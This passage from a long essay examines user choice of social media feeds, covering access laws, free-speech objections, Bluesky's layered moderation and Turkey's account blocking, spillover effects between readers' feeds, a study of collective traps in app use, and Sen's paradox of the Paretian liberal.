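Getting enough posts to rank would be even harder. Suppose a reader in Salt Lake City follows 200 accounts, of which 40 belong to people in Utah, and ten of those people agree to share their posts with her ranker. The act then guarantees the ranker posts from ten accounts, or 5 percent of the accounts she follows. It guarantees nothing from the 160 accounts outside Utah, because it defines a user as someone located in the state. Unless the ranker can get posts some other way, it would have few to rank.

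The ACCESS Act, a federal bill first introduced by US senators in 2019, comes closer to middleware. It would require platforms with more than 100 million monthly US users to let people move their data and to connect with competing services. Users could also appoint an outside agent to manage their settings, content and interactions, which could include filtering their feeds. These agents would have to register with the Federal Trade Commission and couldn't use their access against the user's interests. A House committee approved a version of the bill in 2021, but Congress hasn't passed it.

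The EU's Digital Markets Act requires WhatsApp and Messenger to exchange messages with other messaging services that request it. In November 2025, Meta announced that WhatsApp users in Europe would be able to chat with people on two small services, BirdyChat and Haiket. This duty does not cover feeds, so it does not help someone who wants a different ranking on Instagram. The act required the Commission to consider by May 2026 whether to extend the duty to social networks.

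Another part of the Digital Markets Act, Article 6(9), lets users give outside services continuous access to their own data. It applies to companies the Commission has designated as gatekeepers, including Meta but not X. An Instagram user could give a ranking service years of her likes, from which it could learn a lot about her taste. But the service would still need other people's posts to rank, and her rights don't cover those.

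### Is a feed the platform's own speech?

In the US, platforms can object that ranking posts is speech and that the First Amendment limits how legislators can regulate it. Their main support is *Moody v. NetChoice*, which the Supreme Court decided in July 2024. Texas had prohibited large platforms from removing or demoting posts because of their viewpoint, and Florida had restricted how they treated political candidates and news organizations. The Court sent both cases back because the lower courts hadn't considered everything the laws might apply to. But Justice Elena Kagan wrote for the majority that when Facebook or YouTube uses its own standards to select and order posts for its main feed, it makes expressive choices, much like a newspaper editor. A state can't override those choices just because it would prefer a better balance of opinions.

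If ranking is speech, requiring a platform to offer a second feed looks a bit like requiring a newspaper to print a second front page in an order it didn't choose. Requiring a platform to display an outsider's ranking could be worse, since the platform might strongly disagree with it.

One reply is that not every feed expresses something. The majority left open the case of algorithms that respond only to what users do, without applying any standards of the platform's own. A company that defends its feed as giving people what they want could therefore weaken its claim to be an editor. By this reasoning, MySky, whose makers openly favour constructive posts, would have a stronger claim to protection than a feed that ranks purely by predicted clicks. Few large feeds rely only on user behaviour, though. X, for example, chooses its own weights and filters out gore.

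Supporters can also argue that a second feed leaves the platform's own feed alone. The Texas and Florida laws interfered with the main feed, while a law like Article 38 would let a company keep ranking that feed however it liked. This argument helps but isn't decisive, because in 1974 the Supreme Court struck down a Florida law that gave political candidates a right to reply in newspapers, even though the papers could still print their original criticism. But in the 1990s it upheld a law that made cable companies carry local television stations. A chronological feed that users pick from a menu seems closer to the cable case, because hardly anyone would mistake its order for the company's opinion.

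Another reply is that legislators can regulate a platform's design if the rules don't depend on what posts say, as the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a digital-rights group, argues in *Utah Federal District Court Beats Back NetChoice’s Typically Overbroad Section 230 Arguments*. A rule against profiling, for example, treats posts about abortion and gardening alike. US courts usually judge such rules less strictly than rules about content. However, the judge in the case EPIC discusses, which concerned Utah's law on minors' accounts, later blocked the law on constitutional grounds, so calling a rule a design rule doesn't guarantee that courts will uphold it.

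Access laws can avoid much of the free-speech problem. Utah's act doesn't regulate the company's ranking or require it to show anyone a post. The outside service ranks posts in its own app, so if ranking is speech, that ranking is the service's own speech. I therefore think Utah's approach is safer in court than a US version of Article 38 would be, and much safer than a law that made platforms display outsiders' rankings. The drawback is that users have to leave the app they are used to.

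The Dutch courts treated the freedom to gather information as a fundamental right of Facebook and Instagram users, and as a reason to make Meta change its apps. American courts also recognize that people have some right to receive speech, but in *Moody* the majority focused on the platforms' rights as editors.

### What legislators decide for everyone

A law that gives people more choice still has to settle some conflicts the same way for everyone. In a case like the one Keller imagined, Utah's rule on friends' data lets the cousin decide whether a reader's ranker may have the cousin's posts. This protects the cousin, but it can make the reader's ranker worse if the cousin refuses or just doesn't answer a request. The legislature could instead have let the reader share anything she is allowed to see, in which case the cousin would have had to accept the reader's choice.

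Legislators also decide which options platforms must offer. The EU guarantees a feed without profiling, which suits people who mainly object to companies using their data. It guarantees no option for people who are happy to be profiled but want less outrage, or for residents who want local news first. The Dutch order made it easier to choose between Meta's two rankings, both of which Meta still designs.

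Utah requires social media companies that receive data as outside services to secure it "reasonably". Other third parties, such as a company that only ranks posts, must follow their own privacy notice and security practices, so a company that promises less may owe less. The state can fine violators up to $2,500 for each violation, but the act doesn't specify whether a leak counts as one violation or as one for each person affected. If a ranker leaked the data of 10,000 people, the maximum fine could therefore be $2,500 or $25 million. The state's consumer protection division enforces the act, which doesn't mention any right for the people affected to sue.

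## Rules that users cannot switch off

Platforms, like legislators, can settle conflicts for everyone. Bluesky lets users pick their ranking algorithm, but its baseline rules apply whichever one they pick.

### Four layers of moderation

The lowest layer is the infrastructure. One server stores a user's posts, a relay collects posts from all the servers and sends them out as the firehose, and an App View turns them into pages for apps. Bryan Newbold's *AT Moderation Architecture* explains what each operator can do. When a server suspends an account, the account disappears from every app on the AT Protocol, not just Bluesky. A relay can stop passing on an account's posts or refuse a whole server. An App View can block a single post in all the apps that rely on it.

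The next layer is the moderation built into Bluesky's official app. A labeler attaches labels such as "spam" or "rude" to posts and accounts, and the app hides them or shows a warning. Users can change what most labels do, but Bluesky's *Labels and moderation* lists a few whose effects they can't change, including one that removes a post from feeds and puts a cover over it that nobody can click through.

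A reader can add up to nine other labelers. Bluesky (2024) gave the example of a "Spider Shield" that hides pictures of spiders. These labelers work on top of Bluesky's own labeler, so they can make the app stricter but not more permissive.

Mutes and blocks are the most personal layer. A mute affects only the person who sets it, while a block also stops the blocked person from replying to them. In *Open or Blocked Skies?*, Sokoto and colleagues (2026) studied 34 million users and found that blocking was several orders of magnitude more common than official takedowns and affected the visibility of over 90 percent of content, though any one post may be hidden from only a few people.

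| Layer | Who can change it | What escapes it |
|---|---|---|
| Account server | The server's operator | Moving the account to another server |
| Relay and App View | Their operators | An app that uses a different relay and App View |
| Moderation built into the app | The app's maker | Another app with different moderation |
| Added labelers | The reader, who can remove them | No escape needed |
| Mutes and blocks | The person who set them | The blocked person can often still read public posts while logged out |

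Avoiding the official app's moderation is harder than the table suggests because almost all other apps also use Bluesky's labeler, according to *Bluesky, censorship and country-based moderation* (2025). Apple and Google require social media apps to have moderation, and Bluesky's is free, while moderating tens of millions of accounts independently is expensive.

### Three items, from server to screen

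Bluesky filters out known illegal images of child abuse before they reach the layers that users control. It compares uploads with databases of hashes (digital fingerprints of these images) and removes matches before users or ordinary moderators see them. The *2025 Transparency Report* (Bluesky, 2026) records that in 2025 Bluesky's systems diverted 12,647 items to specialists, who sent 5,238 reports to the US clearinghouse for such material. Switching apps doesn't make the images available, because Bluesky has removed them from its servers. Someone could store them on their own server, but Bluesky's relay and App View can refuse to carry the account, and the law applies to that server too.

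Bluesky leaves legal pornography on the network but labels it. An outside company's software checks every uploaded image and video, and Bluesky automatically converts the results into labels. Adults who have enabled adult content can choose to hide labeled posts, put a warning on them or see them normally. The app hides them from everyone else. In 2025, Bluesky applied 14.2 million labels for adult content and took down fewer than 2,000 items.

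Laws in some places restrict this choice. Britain requires age checks, and Bluesky blocked access from Mississippi for several months in 2025 because it wasn't ready to carry out the checks the state required. The labels can also be wrong. Bluesky calculates that a 1 percent error rate would affect up to 5,000 items a day. If the software mistakes a painter's work for pornography, readers who haven't enabled adult content won't see it, though they didn't choose to filter out paintings.

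A rude post on Bluesky usually gets only a label. Human moderators applied the "rude" label about 295,000 times in 2025, and readers can set the app to ignore it. Bluesky removed about 32,000 items under the same policy, mainly for serious harassment and threats. It can also remove the accounts of people who are rude often enough, and readers have no setting that overrides this.

In October 2025 Bluesky also began putting replies that it judged toxic or off-topic behind an extra click, unless the reader follows their author. Daily reports of antisocial behaviour then fell by about 79 percent. But people can't report replies they haven't opened, so the number of toxic replies may have fallen much less. That may not matter if the aim is to spare readers from seeing them.

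### Hidden in Turkey

In March 2025, Turkish police arrested Ekrem İmamoğlu, Istanbul's mayor and the main opposition party's candidate for president. During the protests that followed, Turkish courts ordered 44 Bluesky accounts blocked, citing national security and public order. Between April 14 and 17, Bluesky stopped showing 18 accounts and two posts to people in Turkey.

Bluesky used a geographic labeler to hide accounts in Turkey. The official app estimates the reader's country from her IP address and adds that country's labeler, which she cannot remove. The same accounts stay visible in other countries. Most other apps don't add these labelers, so a reader in Istanbul can see the hidden accounts by opening a different app. The labels are also public, so anyone can look up which accounts Turkey wanted hidden and even build a custom feed of them.

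*Bluesky, censorship and country-based moderation* argues that this censorship works well enough for the Turkish government, even though it seems very weak. Censors mostly want to limit how many people see something, and few people use another app. Bluesky also avoided the risk that Turkey would block the whole service.

Bluesky decides whether a government's request is legally valid but does not judge whether the law behind it is just. Worldwide, it received 196 legal requests to remove content in 2025 and considered 132 of them valid.

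### When a setting isn't enough

One way to tell which rules could be user settings is to imagine that everyone who sees a post has freely chosen to see it. If the post no longer harms anybody, the rule against it only protects readers, who can decide for themselves. Spider pictures and consensual pornography among adults easily pass this test.

User controls cannot protect a person when someone shares an intimate picture of her without her permission. She can block the account that posted it, but other people can still see the picture, and each willing viewer adds to the harm. The same goes for a post that gives a stranger's home address.

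Sometimes the harm depends on how many people see a post. Suppose someone posts the wrong date for a town's election, and 1 percent of the residents who see it miss the vote. The town loses two votes if 200 residents see the post and 200 votes if 20,000 do. Losing 200 votes would change the result if all of them would have gone to a candidate who lost by 150. That result also affects residents whose labeler hid the post. Bluesky's baseline rules prohibit false information about voting procedures, and making that rule optional would defeat its purpose.

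The law is a separate reason for having rules that users cannot switch off. A company that stores an illegal image can't defend itself by saying that its users wanted to see it. This explains why Bluesky obeys a law, but it doesn't show that the law is good. Turkey's courts also claimed to be preventing harm to others when they invoked public order. Asking whether a rule prevents harm to others is a useful test, but people who disagree about what counts as harm will get different answers.

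Some of Bluesky's baseline rules mainly protect the reader. Its *Community Guidelines* (2025) prohibit promoting eating disorders and extreme dieting, even to adults who look for such posts, whereas graphic violence is often a matter of settings. The best reason for the difference is probably that someone with an eating disorder may seek out these posts while wishing she didn't want them. That reasonably supports a strong default, perhaps with a delay before anyone can change it, but it less clearly supports removing the posts for everyone.

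Rudeness is somewhere in between. A reader can hide an insult, but Bluesky notes that hostility drives people away from posting, and others who would have liked to read their posts miss out too.

### Who writes the rules

Bluesky sets the baseline rules for its own app and has the final say on every post and account. While revising its guidelines in 2025, it received more than 14,000 comments. According to Bluesky's *Building Healthier Social Media* (2025), it responded by making vague terms more specific and adding protections for journalism, education and advocacy, but commenters had no power to reject the final guidelines.

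Governments also set some of the rules that users cannot switch off. Digital Watch's *Bluesky updates rules and invites user feedback ahead of October rollout* (2025) names three laws behind Bluesky's revised rules: Britain's Online Safety Act, the EU's Digital Services Act and the US TAKE IT DOWN Act, which covers intimate images shared without consent.

Even the rule against sexual images of children, which hardly anyone opposes, requires someone to decide what it covers. Platformer's *Inside Bluesky's big growth surge* describes how Aaron Rodericks, Bluesky's head of trust and safety, had to judge a sexualized picture of a dragon that looked partly like a human child. The artist claimed that the dragon was 9,000 years old. Bluesky removed the picture, although its guidelines didn't mention dragons. The 2025 guidelines cover "minor-aged characters", including drawn ones, which makes such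 cases easier, but someone still has to judge how old a character looks.

Users can appeal moderation decisions, and a person reviews each appeal. About 267,500 users appealed in 2025, less than 1 percent of the total, and Bluesky takes this as a sign that most decisions go unchallenged. But users can't appeal decisions they don't know about. Rodericks (2026), in *Introducing the moderation inbox*, writes that Bluesky usually sent no message when it labelled a post as adult content, and had no way to contact people whose accounts were on independent servers. The inbox, released as an optional beta on October 30, 2026, should help with both problems.

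Bluesky's moderation inbox shows users whether they have strikes for breaking the rules, but not how many strikes lead to a permanent ban (Rijo, 2026, *Bluesky app gains a moderation inbox that shows strikes against accounts*). The transparency report is unclear on this, saying in one place that a single critical violation means permanent removal and in another that an account can have up to four. A user who wants to argue that a ban was disproportionate needs to know which is right, and would have to make the argument to the company that wrote and enforced the rule.

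### Separating the law from house rules

In August 2025, Keller and two other scholars of platform regulation, Martin Husovec and Mallory Knodel, asked Bluesky to also maintain a shared collection of "presumptively legal" posts that any app could build on. Under their proposal, the Stanford Center for Internet and Society's *Bluesky Community Guidelines Input* (2025), Bluesky would exclude material it knew it had a legal reason to remove, such as known child abuse images and posts that credible legal notices had identified as unlawful. It would not exclude a post just for breaking its own guidelines.

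Without such a collection, each small app would have to answer the same legal demands itself, which few could afford. An app for blunt political argument that used the collection could show posts that Bluesky considers too rude, and could spend its money on moderating arguments rather than on lawyers.

The proposal would give Bluesky more influence over what is legal to show and less over what is polite. If it accepted a false copyright notice, the post could disappear from every app that used the collection. Keller and her co-authors acknowledge that differences between national laws make the task harder, and they don't propose a specific design. Leaving out whatever any country prohibits would apply Turkey's orders worldwide, while following only US law would leave European apps with much of the work.

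Paul Frazee, who works on the protocol at Bluesky, was surprised to find that all the company's account suspensions operated at the server level. Someone suspended for breaking Bluesky's own rules could therefore also lose access to Leaflet and Tangled, two independent apps that use the same accounts. Frazee promised that Bluesky would switch to labels that other apps could ignore, except in cases involving the law or abuse of the network. It is unclear whether Bluesky has finished the change.

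### Pressure on a single referee

The Trump administration's arrival on Bluesky in autumn 2025 showed why it matters who controls the baseline. Hingle (2025) argues in *'Composable Moderation' May Protect Bluesky from Political Pressure* that the company risks government retaliation if it acts against an official account that breaks the rules. If it does nothing, it may lose the trust of users who came for protection from abuse. Hingle proposes letting many services make these decisions, so that no single team is worth pressuring.

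Users already make part of the decision themselves by blocking accounts. More than 92,000 had blocked the White House within 48 hours, according to Mediaite's *The White House Joins BlueSky and Instantly Becomes the 2nd-Most Blocked Account*. Blocking works for people who don't want to see an account, but not for those who think Bluesky shouldn't host it at all. When Bluesky verified the account of ICE, the US immigration enforcement agency, some users objected because it looked like an endorsement. *On ICE, Verification, and Presence As Harm* notes that banning the agency would also have been a political act.

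More than 28,000 people signed a petition asking Bluesky to enforce its rules against the journalist Jesse Singal. The petition's organizers accused him of sharing a patient's private medical information. Singal replied that the information didn't identify anyone, and Bluesky decided that he had broken no rule, according to TheWrap's *Bluesky’s Post-Election Boom Is Fading. Is Its Culture Playing a Role?*. If the accusation was true, the person harmed was the patient, and other users could not undo that harm by blocking Singal.

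Others responded with a community labeler that puts a "Jesse Singal Follower" badge on accounts that follow him. *Bluesky: Exit, Voice, and Platform Loyalty* (2025), an article on the website Naked Capitalism, reports that the badge also appeared on the account of Renée DiResta, one of the researchers behind MySky. Readers choose whether to use the labeler, which labels people whether or not they agree to it.

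Hingle is probably right that a network with many moderators would be harder to pressure, but most of Bluesky's users would first have to spread across different apps. Turkey needed only one company's cooperation because nearly everyone used that company's app.

### Blacksky

Blacksky, which the technologist Rudy Fraser launched in 2023, is a community for Black users, many of whom used to be part of Black Twitter. It has gone further than most communities in moderating itself. Its labeler covers anti-Black harassment and misogynoir (hatred of Black women), among other things, and Blacksky changes its labels with input from a community assembly. Bluesky users can subscribe to the labeler, but Blacksky's own web app has it built in.

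The labeler can't delete anything from the network, but Blacksky can block banned accounts from loading its feeds, a feature it calls "Banned from TV". A label hides a harasser from members but doesn't stop him from using the feed to find people to harass. Blocking his access to the feed does, though he could still find members' public posts some other way.

Blacksky said in a comment on the newsletter New Public that more than two million people have used its feeds and moderation service. Its community helped pay for a relay so that Blacksky wouldn't depend on Bluesky's. Blacksky also runs a server for accounts.

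Even so, independence from Bluesky has come slowly. By mid-2025 a few people were using the network without any of Bluesky's infrastructure, according to a *Bluesky Report*. But that October, Sheffield (2025) argued in *User ban controversy reveals Bluesky’s decentralized aspiration isn’t reality* that even the biggest alternative network still wasn't independent, citing a dispute over a banned user. By January 2026 Blacksky had its own App View. It still uses Bluesky's labels to keep sexually explicit images out of its main feeds. This makes sense for a small organization, but it means that Blacksky inherits some of Bluesky's mistakes.

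Blacksky still faces difficult decisions when it runs its own moderation. Its guidelines generally allow a Black user to reclaim a slur among friends, or anyone to quote one in order to condemn it. They also provide a label for anti-Black rhetoric, including some "respectability politics", the idea that Black people should win acceptance by behaving in ways that others approve of. Some members may see a post expressing that idea as harmful, and others as one side of an old argument within the community. Members can contest the label through the assembly, an option Bluesky's users don't have. Those who lose the argument still get a label they didn't want, though people who share a history and some values may find it easier to agree than 41 million strangers would.

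### How much is left to dispute?

A small set of mandatory rules avoids many disputes. Nobody has to decide whether pornography belongs on Bluesky, because adults can choose whether to see it. Much of what Bluesky removes is also uncontroversial. In 2025, spam, impersonation and similar deception made up 81 percent of the manual enforcement that Bluesky could attribute to a policy.

But those numbers are counts of decisions, and a dispute's importance doesn't depend on how many decisions it involves. Removing a million spam accounts may cause less conflict than keeping Singal's. Even a rule everyone supports can cause a serious dispute when Bluesky applies it badly. Engadget's *Bluesky now has a dedicated 'moderation inbox'* cites a *Guardian* report that Bluesky's spam filter regularly deactivated the accounts of Palestinians raising money for supplies. Because users can handle matters of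 taste in their settings, the disputes left for Bluesky's baseline rules are about privacy, violence and who may take part. These are harder to settle by compromise, and many people now expect one company to settle them.

Concentrating these disputes is less of a problem if people can leave. Someone who finds Bluesky too strict about rudeness, or too lenient about racism, could switch to an app with different rules and keep her account and friends. That is a good reason to keep house rules out of the shared infrastructure, as Keller and her co-authors want.

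A rule that protects someone other than the reader doesn't work if readers can avoid it by switching apps. If a man's home address disappears from Bluesky but stays up in another app, the people most eager to find him will use the other app. He needs a rule that covers both apps, which requires a common decision about what counts as exposing him. The law can provide that decision when the post is illegal. When the post is legal but dangerous, the collection that Keller and her co-authors propose would leave it available to every app, and he would have to persuade each one to take it down.

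## How one person's feed affects other people

A spillover is an effect of one person's choice of feed on people who didn't make that choice. The man whose home address stays up in another app suffers an extreme one. Milder spillovers may be common, and some are welcome. On Bluesky, for example, a reader with unusual taste can, by liking good posts, help the For You feed find them for strangers.

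If people's feeds affect others enough, everyone can choose the feed that suits them best and still end up worse off than if nobody could choose.

### How the effects spread

The most obvious route is reposting. Someone who picks an outrage feed sees more outrage and passes some of it on to followers, who may have picked a calm feed. Nobody doubts that this happens, but the size of the effect is hard to measure. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge and Piccardi's experiment on X both changed the feeds of scattered individuals and compared them with other individuals. This design measures a feed's effect on its reader well, but it would mostly miss the effect on that reader's followers. A better test would change the feeds of half the people in some groups of friends and compare the other half with people in groups where nobody's feed had changed.

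Authors also learn from the response they get. If most readers choose rankers that reward anger, people who want an audience have a reason to write angrier posts, and readers with calm feeds have fewer calm posts to choose from. This incentive existed on Twitter in 2023, when Milli and colleagues found that engagement-ranked tweets expressed much more anger than chronological ones. But they compared tweets that people had already written, so they couldn't tell whether authors changed their style in response to the ranking. Bier's claim that a change in X's weights reduced ragebait doesn't settle this either, because X may have shown fewer angry posts while people kept writing as many. The clearest evidence that authors adapt to feeds is a harmless habit on Bluesky, where people add a hashtag or an emoji to get a post into a custom feed.

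Authors can also lose reach when readers switch feeds. When people started using Paper Skygest, a larger share of their likes went to posts about papers, so other posts got a smaller share, though not necessarily fewer likes. Even a real loss isn't necessarily unjust, since a cartoonist has no right to a biologist's attention. The loss matters more when the author is a local reporter, because the town is also worse off if fewer people read about its water supply.

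Harassment is a more serious problem. A custom feed can gather posts by people strangers would otherwise have trouble finding. If 2,000 people see a post in a feed about living with a disability, and only one in 200 insults its author, she still gets ten insults. Blacksky's moderators stop banned accounts from loading Blacksky's feeds, evidently because they think harassers use feeds this way. That is reasonable evidence that the problem exists, but not of how often harassment starts in a feed.

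Finally, feeds may change what people believe and how they vote, which affects everyone they share a government with. The effect on beliefs has the best evidence of any spillover route, but the results are mixed. Gauthier and colleagues' experiment on X found an effect on opinions, while the experiment on Facebook and Instagram did not. There is much less evidence that feeds change votes, partly because the X experiment took place in the summer of 2023, when there was no national election.

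### Quitting alone and quitting together

The strongest evidence that one person's social media use can make others worse off comes from a study of whole apps rather than feeds. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2024), in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, asked more than 1,000 US college students in 2023 how much they would have to be paid to give up TikTok or Instagram for four weeks.

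Students had a reason to answer honestly. The researchers told them that a computer might later generate a random offer for them, which would take effect only if it met the price they had given. A student who exaggerated her price could therefore miss an offer she would have been glad to take.

The researchers asked each student about three situations. In the first, she would quit the app alone. In the second, the researchers would also ask all other participating students at her university to quit in exchange for money. In the third, all participants, including her, would have to quit together. The table shows the averages for people who used the app.

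| Situation | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Quitting alone | Would need $55 | Would need $47 |
| Quitting when others have been asked to quit | Would need $39 | Would need $37 |
| Everyone quitting together | Would pay $24 | Would pay $6 |

The average TikTok user wanted $55 to stop using the app, but would have paid $24 to have everyone on campus quit for a month. *Product market traps in social media* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2026) reports that when non-users were included, the average amount people would pay for everyone to quit rose to $43 for TikTok and $9 for Instagram. The paper calls this a product market trap, in which people feel they have to use a product because others do, although they would prefer that it didn't exist.

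The two answers are consistent because they compare using the app with different alternatives. Write u(1, X) for a student's well-being when she uses the app and a share X of other people do too, and u(0, X) for her well-being when she doesn't use it but they do. The app is free, so

value of using it = u(1, X) − u(0, X)

value of its existence = u(1, X) − u(0, 0)

Economists usually measure the first value and assume that a product doesn't affect people who don't use it, which would make the two values equal. If we set u(0, 0) to 0, subtracting the first value from the second gives u(0, X), the well-being of someone who is left out. For TikTok that is −24 − 55 = −79. Taken at face value, the average user would be $79 worse off without TikTok for four weeks if everyone else had it than if nobody did. For Instagram the figure is $53.

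The researchers also asked people who wanted an app gone why they kept using it. The most common reason was fear of missing out, given by 76 percent of these Instagram users and 40 percent of these TikTok users. As a check, the researchers ran a similar experiment on map apps, where being left out is less of a concern. Students valued the existence of those apps, and only 5 percent said they would prefer a world without them.

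The dollar amounts are uncertain for two reasons. Only 57 percent of people who started the TikTok survey and 46 percent of those who started the Instagram survey agreed to take part in the deactivation study, and they may have liked the apps less than those who declined. Also, the mass deactivation would go ahead only if two thirds of the students at a university signed up, and participants in the Instagram study put the chance of that at about 45 percent. This doubt probably didn't create the result, though, since participants who thought the deactivation more likely valued the platform's existence even less.

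The share of people who feel trapped is also uncertain. Sixty percent of TikTok users would pay for everyone to quit for four weeks, but only 33 percent said they would prefer to live in a world without the app. Many students might enjoy a month off with their friends and still want TikTok back afterwards. Fewer Instagram users would pay for everyone to quit (46 percent) than would prefer a world without the app (57 percent).

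Choosing a different feed should cause less fear of missing out than deleting an app, because someone who moves from Discover to MySky keeps her account and can still read her friends' posts. The result therefore doesn't show that people would pay to abolish engagement ranking. Researchers could test this with the same method, by asking people how much they would need to be paid to give up an engagement-ranked feed while others kept it, and how much they would pay for everyone in their town to give it up.

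How much someone values a feed might also depend on which feeds other people use. Bursztyn, Gentzkow and colleagues (2025) found in *Measuring Markets for Network Goods* that people valued other social apps much more if a ban forced all US users off TikTok together than if they were the only ones to leave. Similarly, a constructive feed might be worth little to the first person in a group of friends who chooses it, but much more once the others have chosen it too and changed how they talk to each other.

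### A feed that everyone picks and everyone regrets

A hypothetical game shows how feeds could trap people even if they have no fear of missing out. A town has 1,001 residents, and each can choose an engagement-ranked feed that raises their own payoff by 1. But the feed also makes its users a little more hostile, which lowers each resident's payoff by 3 times the share of other residents who use it.

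| Share of others with the feed | Result with the feed | Result without it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0 |
| One third | 0 | −1 |
| Half | −0.5 | −1.5 |
| All | −2 | −3 |

A resident is better off by 1 if she takes the feed, whatever the others do. So everyone takes it and ends up with −2. If nobody had it, everyone would get 0.

In this game, a resident would pay up to 1 to keep her own feed and up to 2 to get rid of everyone's. Both answers are sincere, and no one has made a mistake or lacks self-control. In the terms Bursztyn and colleagues use, the value of using the feed is 1 and the value of its existence is −2. A study of only which feeds people chose would correctly show that this one was very popular.

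The harm is easy to overlook because it is spread across many people. When one more user joins, each of the other 1,000 residents loses 3/1,000, or 0.003, which nobody would notice. Together they lose 3, three times what the new user gains.

Competition between rankers wouldn't help. Suppose a rival offers a feed that benefits its user by 1.2 but harms others by 4 times the share of people who use it. Everyone switches, and each person ends up with 1.2 − 4 = −2.8. Bursztyn and colleagues similarly write that splitting the platform market among more companies wouldn't obviously weaken the trap.

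For the same reason, people can reject a feed that would make everyone better off. Suppose a constructive feed is slightly dull, which makes its reader worse off by 0.2, but it gives each resident a benefit equal to the share of others who use it. If everyone used it, each resident would gain 0.8 overall. But each is better off by 0.2 without it, whatever the others do, so nobody chooses it. A real example may be Add News, the ranker in the Prosocial Ranking Challenge that lowered polarization but made people's experiences worse.

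The game's result depends heavily on the multiplier of 3, which is made up. If the harm to each person were half the share of others who have the feed, everyone would choose it and get 0.5, which is better than nothing. Choosing the feed leaves everyone worse off only if the multiplier is greater than 1. For real feeds, the multiplier would have to combine all the routes above, most of which nobody has measured well. The game shows that free choice can make everyone worse off, but it isn't evidence that engagement ranking has done so.

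### One post and two readers

People can also disagree about what others should read even when nobody's reading does any harm. In *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal* (1970), the economist Amartya Sen proved that respecting each person's private choices can conflict with giving people what they all want. His example involved two people, one prudish and one lewd, who might read a copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*, a novel once notorious for its sex scenes.

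In a version for feeds, a lewd post replaces the book, and the app can show it to A, to B or to nobody. A is prudish and would prefer that nobody saw it, but she would rather see it herself than let B enjoy it. B would like to see the post, but would like it even more if A had to see it instead.

| | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's ranking | Nobody sees it | A sees it | B sees it |
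| B's ranking | A sees it | B sees it | Nobody sees it |

Suppose that each person has the final say over their own exposure, and that if both prefer one option to another, the app never picks the one they like less. This leads to three conclusions:

1. "Nobody sees it" and "A sees it" differ only in what A sees, so A decides. Nobody beats A.
2. "B sees it" and "nobody sees it" differ only in what B sees, so B decides. B beats nobody.
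3. Both of them prefer "A sees it" to "B sees it". A beats B.

Together, these form a cycle:

nobody > A > B > nobody

Whichever of the three options the app chooses, another beats it. Adding a fourth, in which both see the post, wouldn't help. It differs from "only B sees it" only in what A sees, so it loses to that option if A would rather not look.

Sen's theorem proves that no rule for making a collective choice can meet three conditions at once: it gives an answer whatever people prefer, it never picks an option if everyone prefers another, and it gives at least two people the final say over at least one pair of options each. The last condition is very weak, since most people want a say over far more than one pair. The example of A and B's post proves the theorem for two pairs that share an option. If A and B had the final say over the same pair, the rule couldn't follow both when they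 disagreed.

The remaining case has four different options, with A deciding between w and x and B between y and z. Suppose their rankings are

A: z > w > x > y

B: x > y > z > w

A's choice puts w above x, and B's choice puts y above z. Both prefer x to y and z to w. This gives another cycle, w > x > y > z > w, which completes the proof.

In practice, an app still produces an outcome. If A and B each set their own filters, A hides the post and B looks at it, though both would have preferred that A see it and B not. This resembles the game in the town, where everyone did what was best for themselves and ended up with a result they all liked less than another they could have had.

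The reasons are very different, though. In the town, residents suffer from their neighbours' hostility whether or not they care about anyone's feed. A suffers only because she dislikes the thought of B enjoying the post, so the cycle would disappear if she stopped caring about what B reads.

This distinction isn't always clear in real cases. Someone who doesn't want her brother to read conspiracy theories may disapprove of them or fear that he will stop taking his medicine, and often both are true.

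### Ways out of the cycle

The philosopher Allan Gibbard's solution was to let people waive their rights. Karni calls rights that can be waived "alienable" in *Collective Rationality, Unanimity and Liberal Ethics*. A has the right to hide the post, but if she uses it, B will use his right to see it, which is the result she likes least. So she waives her right and looks at the post herself. Both prefer this to what their filters would have produced.

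Applied to feeds, waivable rights would let people make deals about what they read. Two friends might agree that one will read an article if the other gives up an outrage feed for a week. Such deals could work well between people who trust each other, but they are much harder among strangers. B could promise not to look at a post and then open it in another app, and nobody can negotiate with thousands of people about every post, though software agents might make some of these deals easier. It is also somewhat odd for A to read a post she dislikes only to deprive B of it.

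The philosopher Robert Nozick denied that rights belong in a ranking of outcomes. On his view, which Ungureanu examines in an article on Sen's theorem, people first settle certain facts by exercising their rights, and any collective decision is limited to what is left. Here, A decides not to see the post and B decides to see it. Those choices leave nothing to decide collectively, so nobody needs to consider that both prefer the opposite.

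This is close to how custom feeds work. An app that followed Nozick would never ask A what B should see. This rule is simple, and it protects people with unpopular tastes from their neighbours' disapproval. But A and B still end up with one result when both prefer another, and Nozick would have to accept that to protect their rights. His answer also leaves open which choices a person has a right to make. If a feed helps its readers harass someone, calling the choice of feed a private matter would assume what needs to be argued.

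*Individual Rights Revisited* (Gaertner, Pattanaik and Suzumura, 1992) objects to Sen's definition of a right, under which A has a right over a pair of options only if her preference between them always prevails. The paper instead describes rights with a game form, which specifies what each player may do and the outcome of every combination of moves, but not the players' preferences. On this account, A has a right to choose her feed if she may pick any feed on the list, whether or not she likes the result.

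Another invented example shows why this might fit our ideas about rights better. Ann wants to read the same feed as Bob so that they can talk about it, while Bob wants a different feed from hers. They choose at the same time between a science feed and a news feed. Ann picks science because she guesses that Bob will, but he picks news. She would have preferred that they both read news, a result that differs from the actual one only in her own choice. By Sen's definition, the actual result therefore fails to respect her right, even though she was free to pick news and just guessed wrong.

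If rights are permitted moves, an app has to let each reader choose a ranker, hide posts and change her mind, but it doesn't have to guarantee the result she prefers, even about her own feed. This makes feed choice easier to guarantee, but A and B can still end up with the bad result, because A may hide the post and B may open it when both would have preferred the reverse. Sen also replied that someone has to decide which moves to permit. On a social network, that means deciding whether a person may build a feed from strangers' posts, repost a picture or reply to someone who has blocked him. Permitting any of these affects other people, so whoever decides needs reasons based on the consequences.

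Sen himself questioned unanimity, the intuitive rule that if everyone prefers one result to another, the group should too. A and B agree only because each wants to control what the other reads, and this is a poor reason to override their choices about their own reading. In *Rights* (1996), Sen returned to what "preference" and "unanimity" mean in light of the paradox. He also thought the paradox raised questions about how people form their preferences when their lives affect one another.

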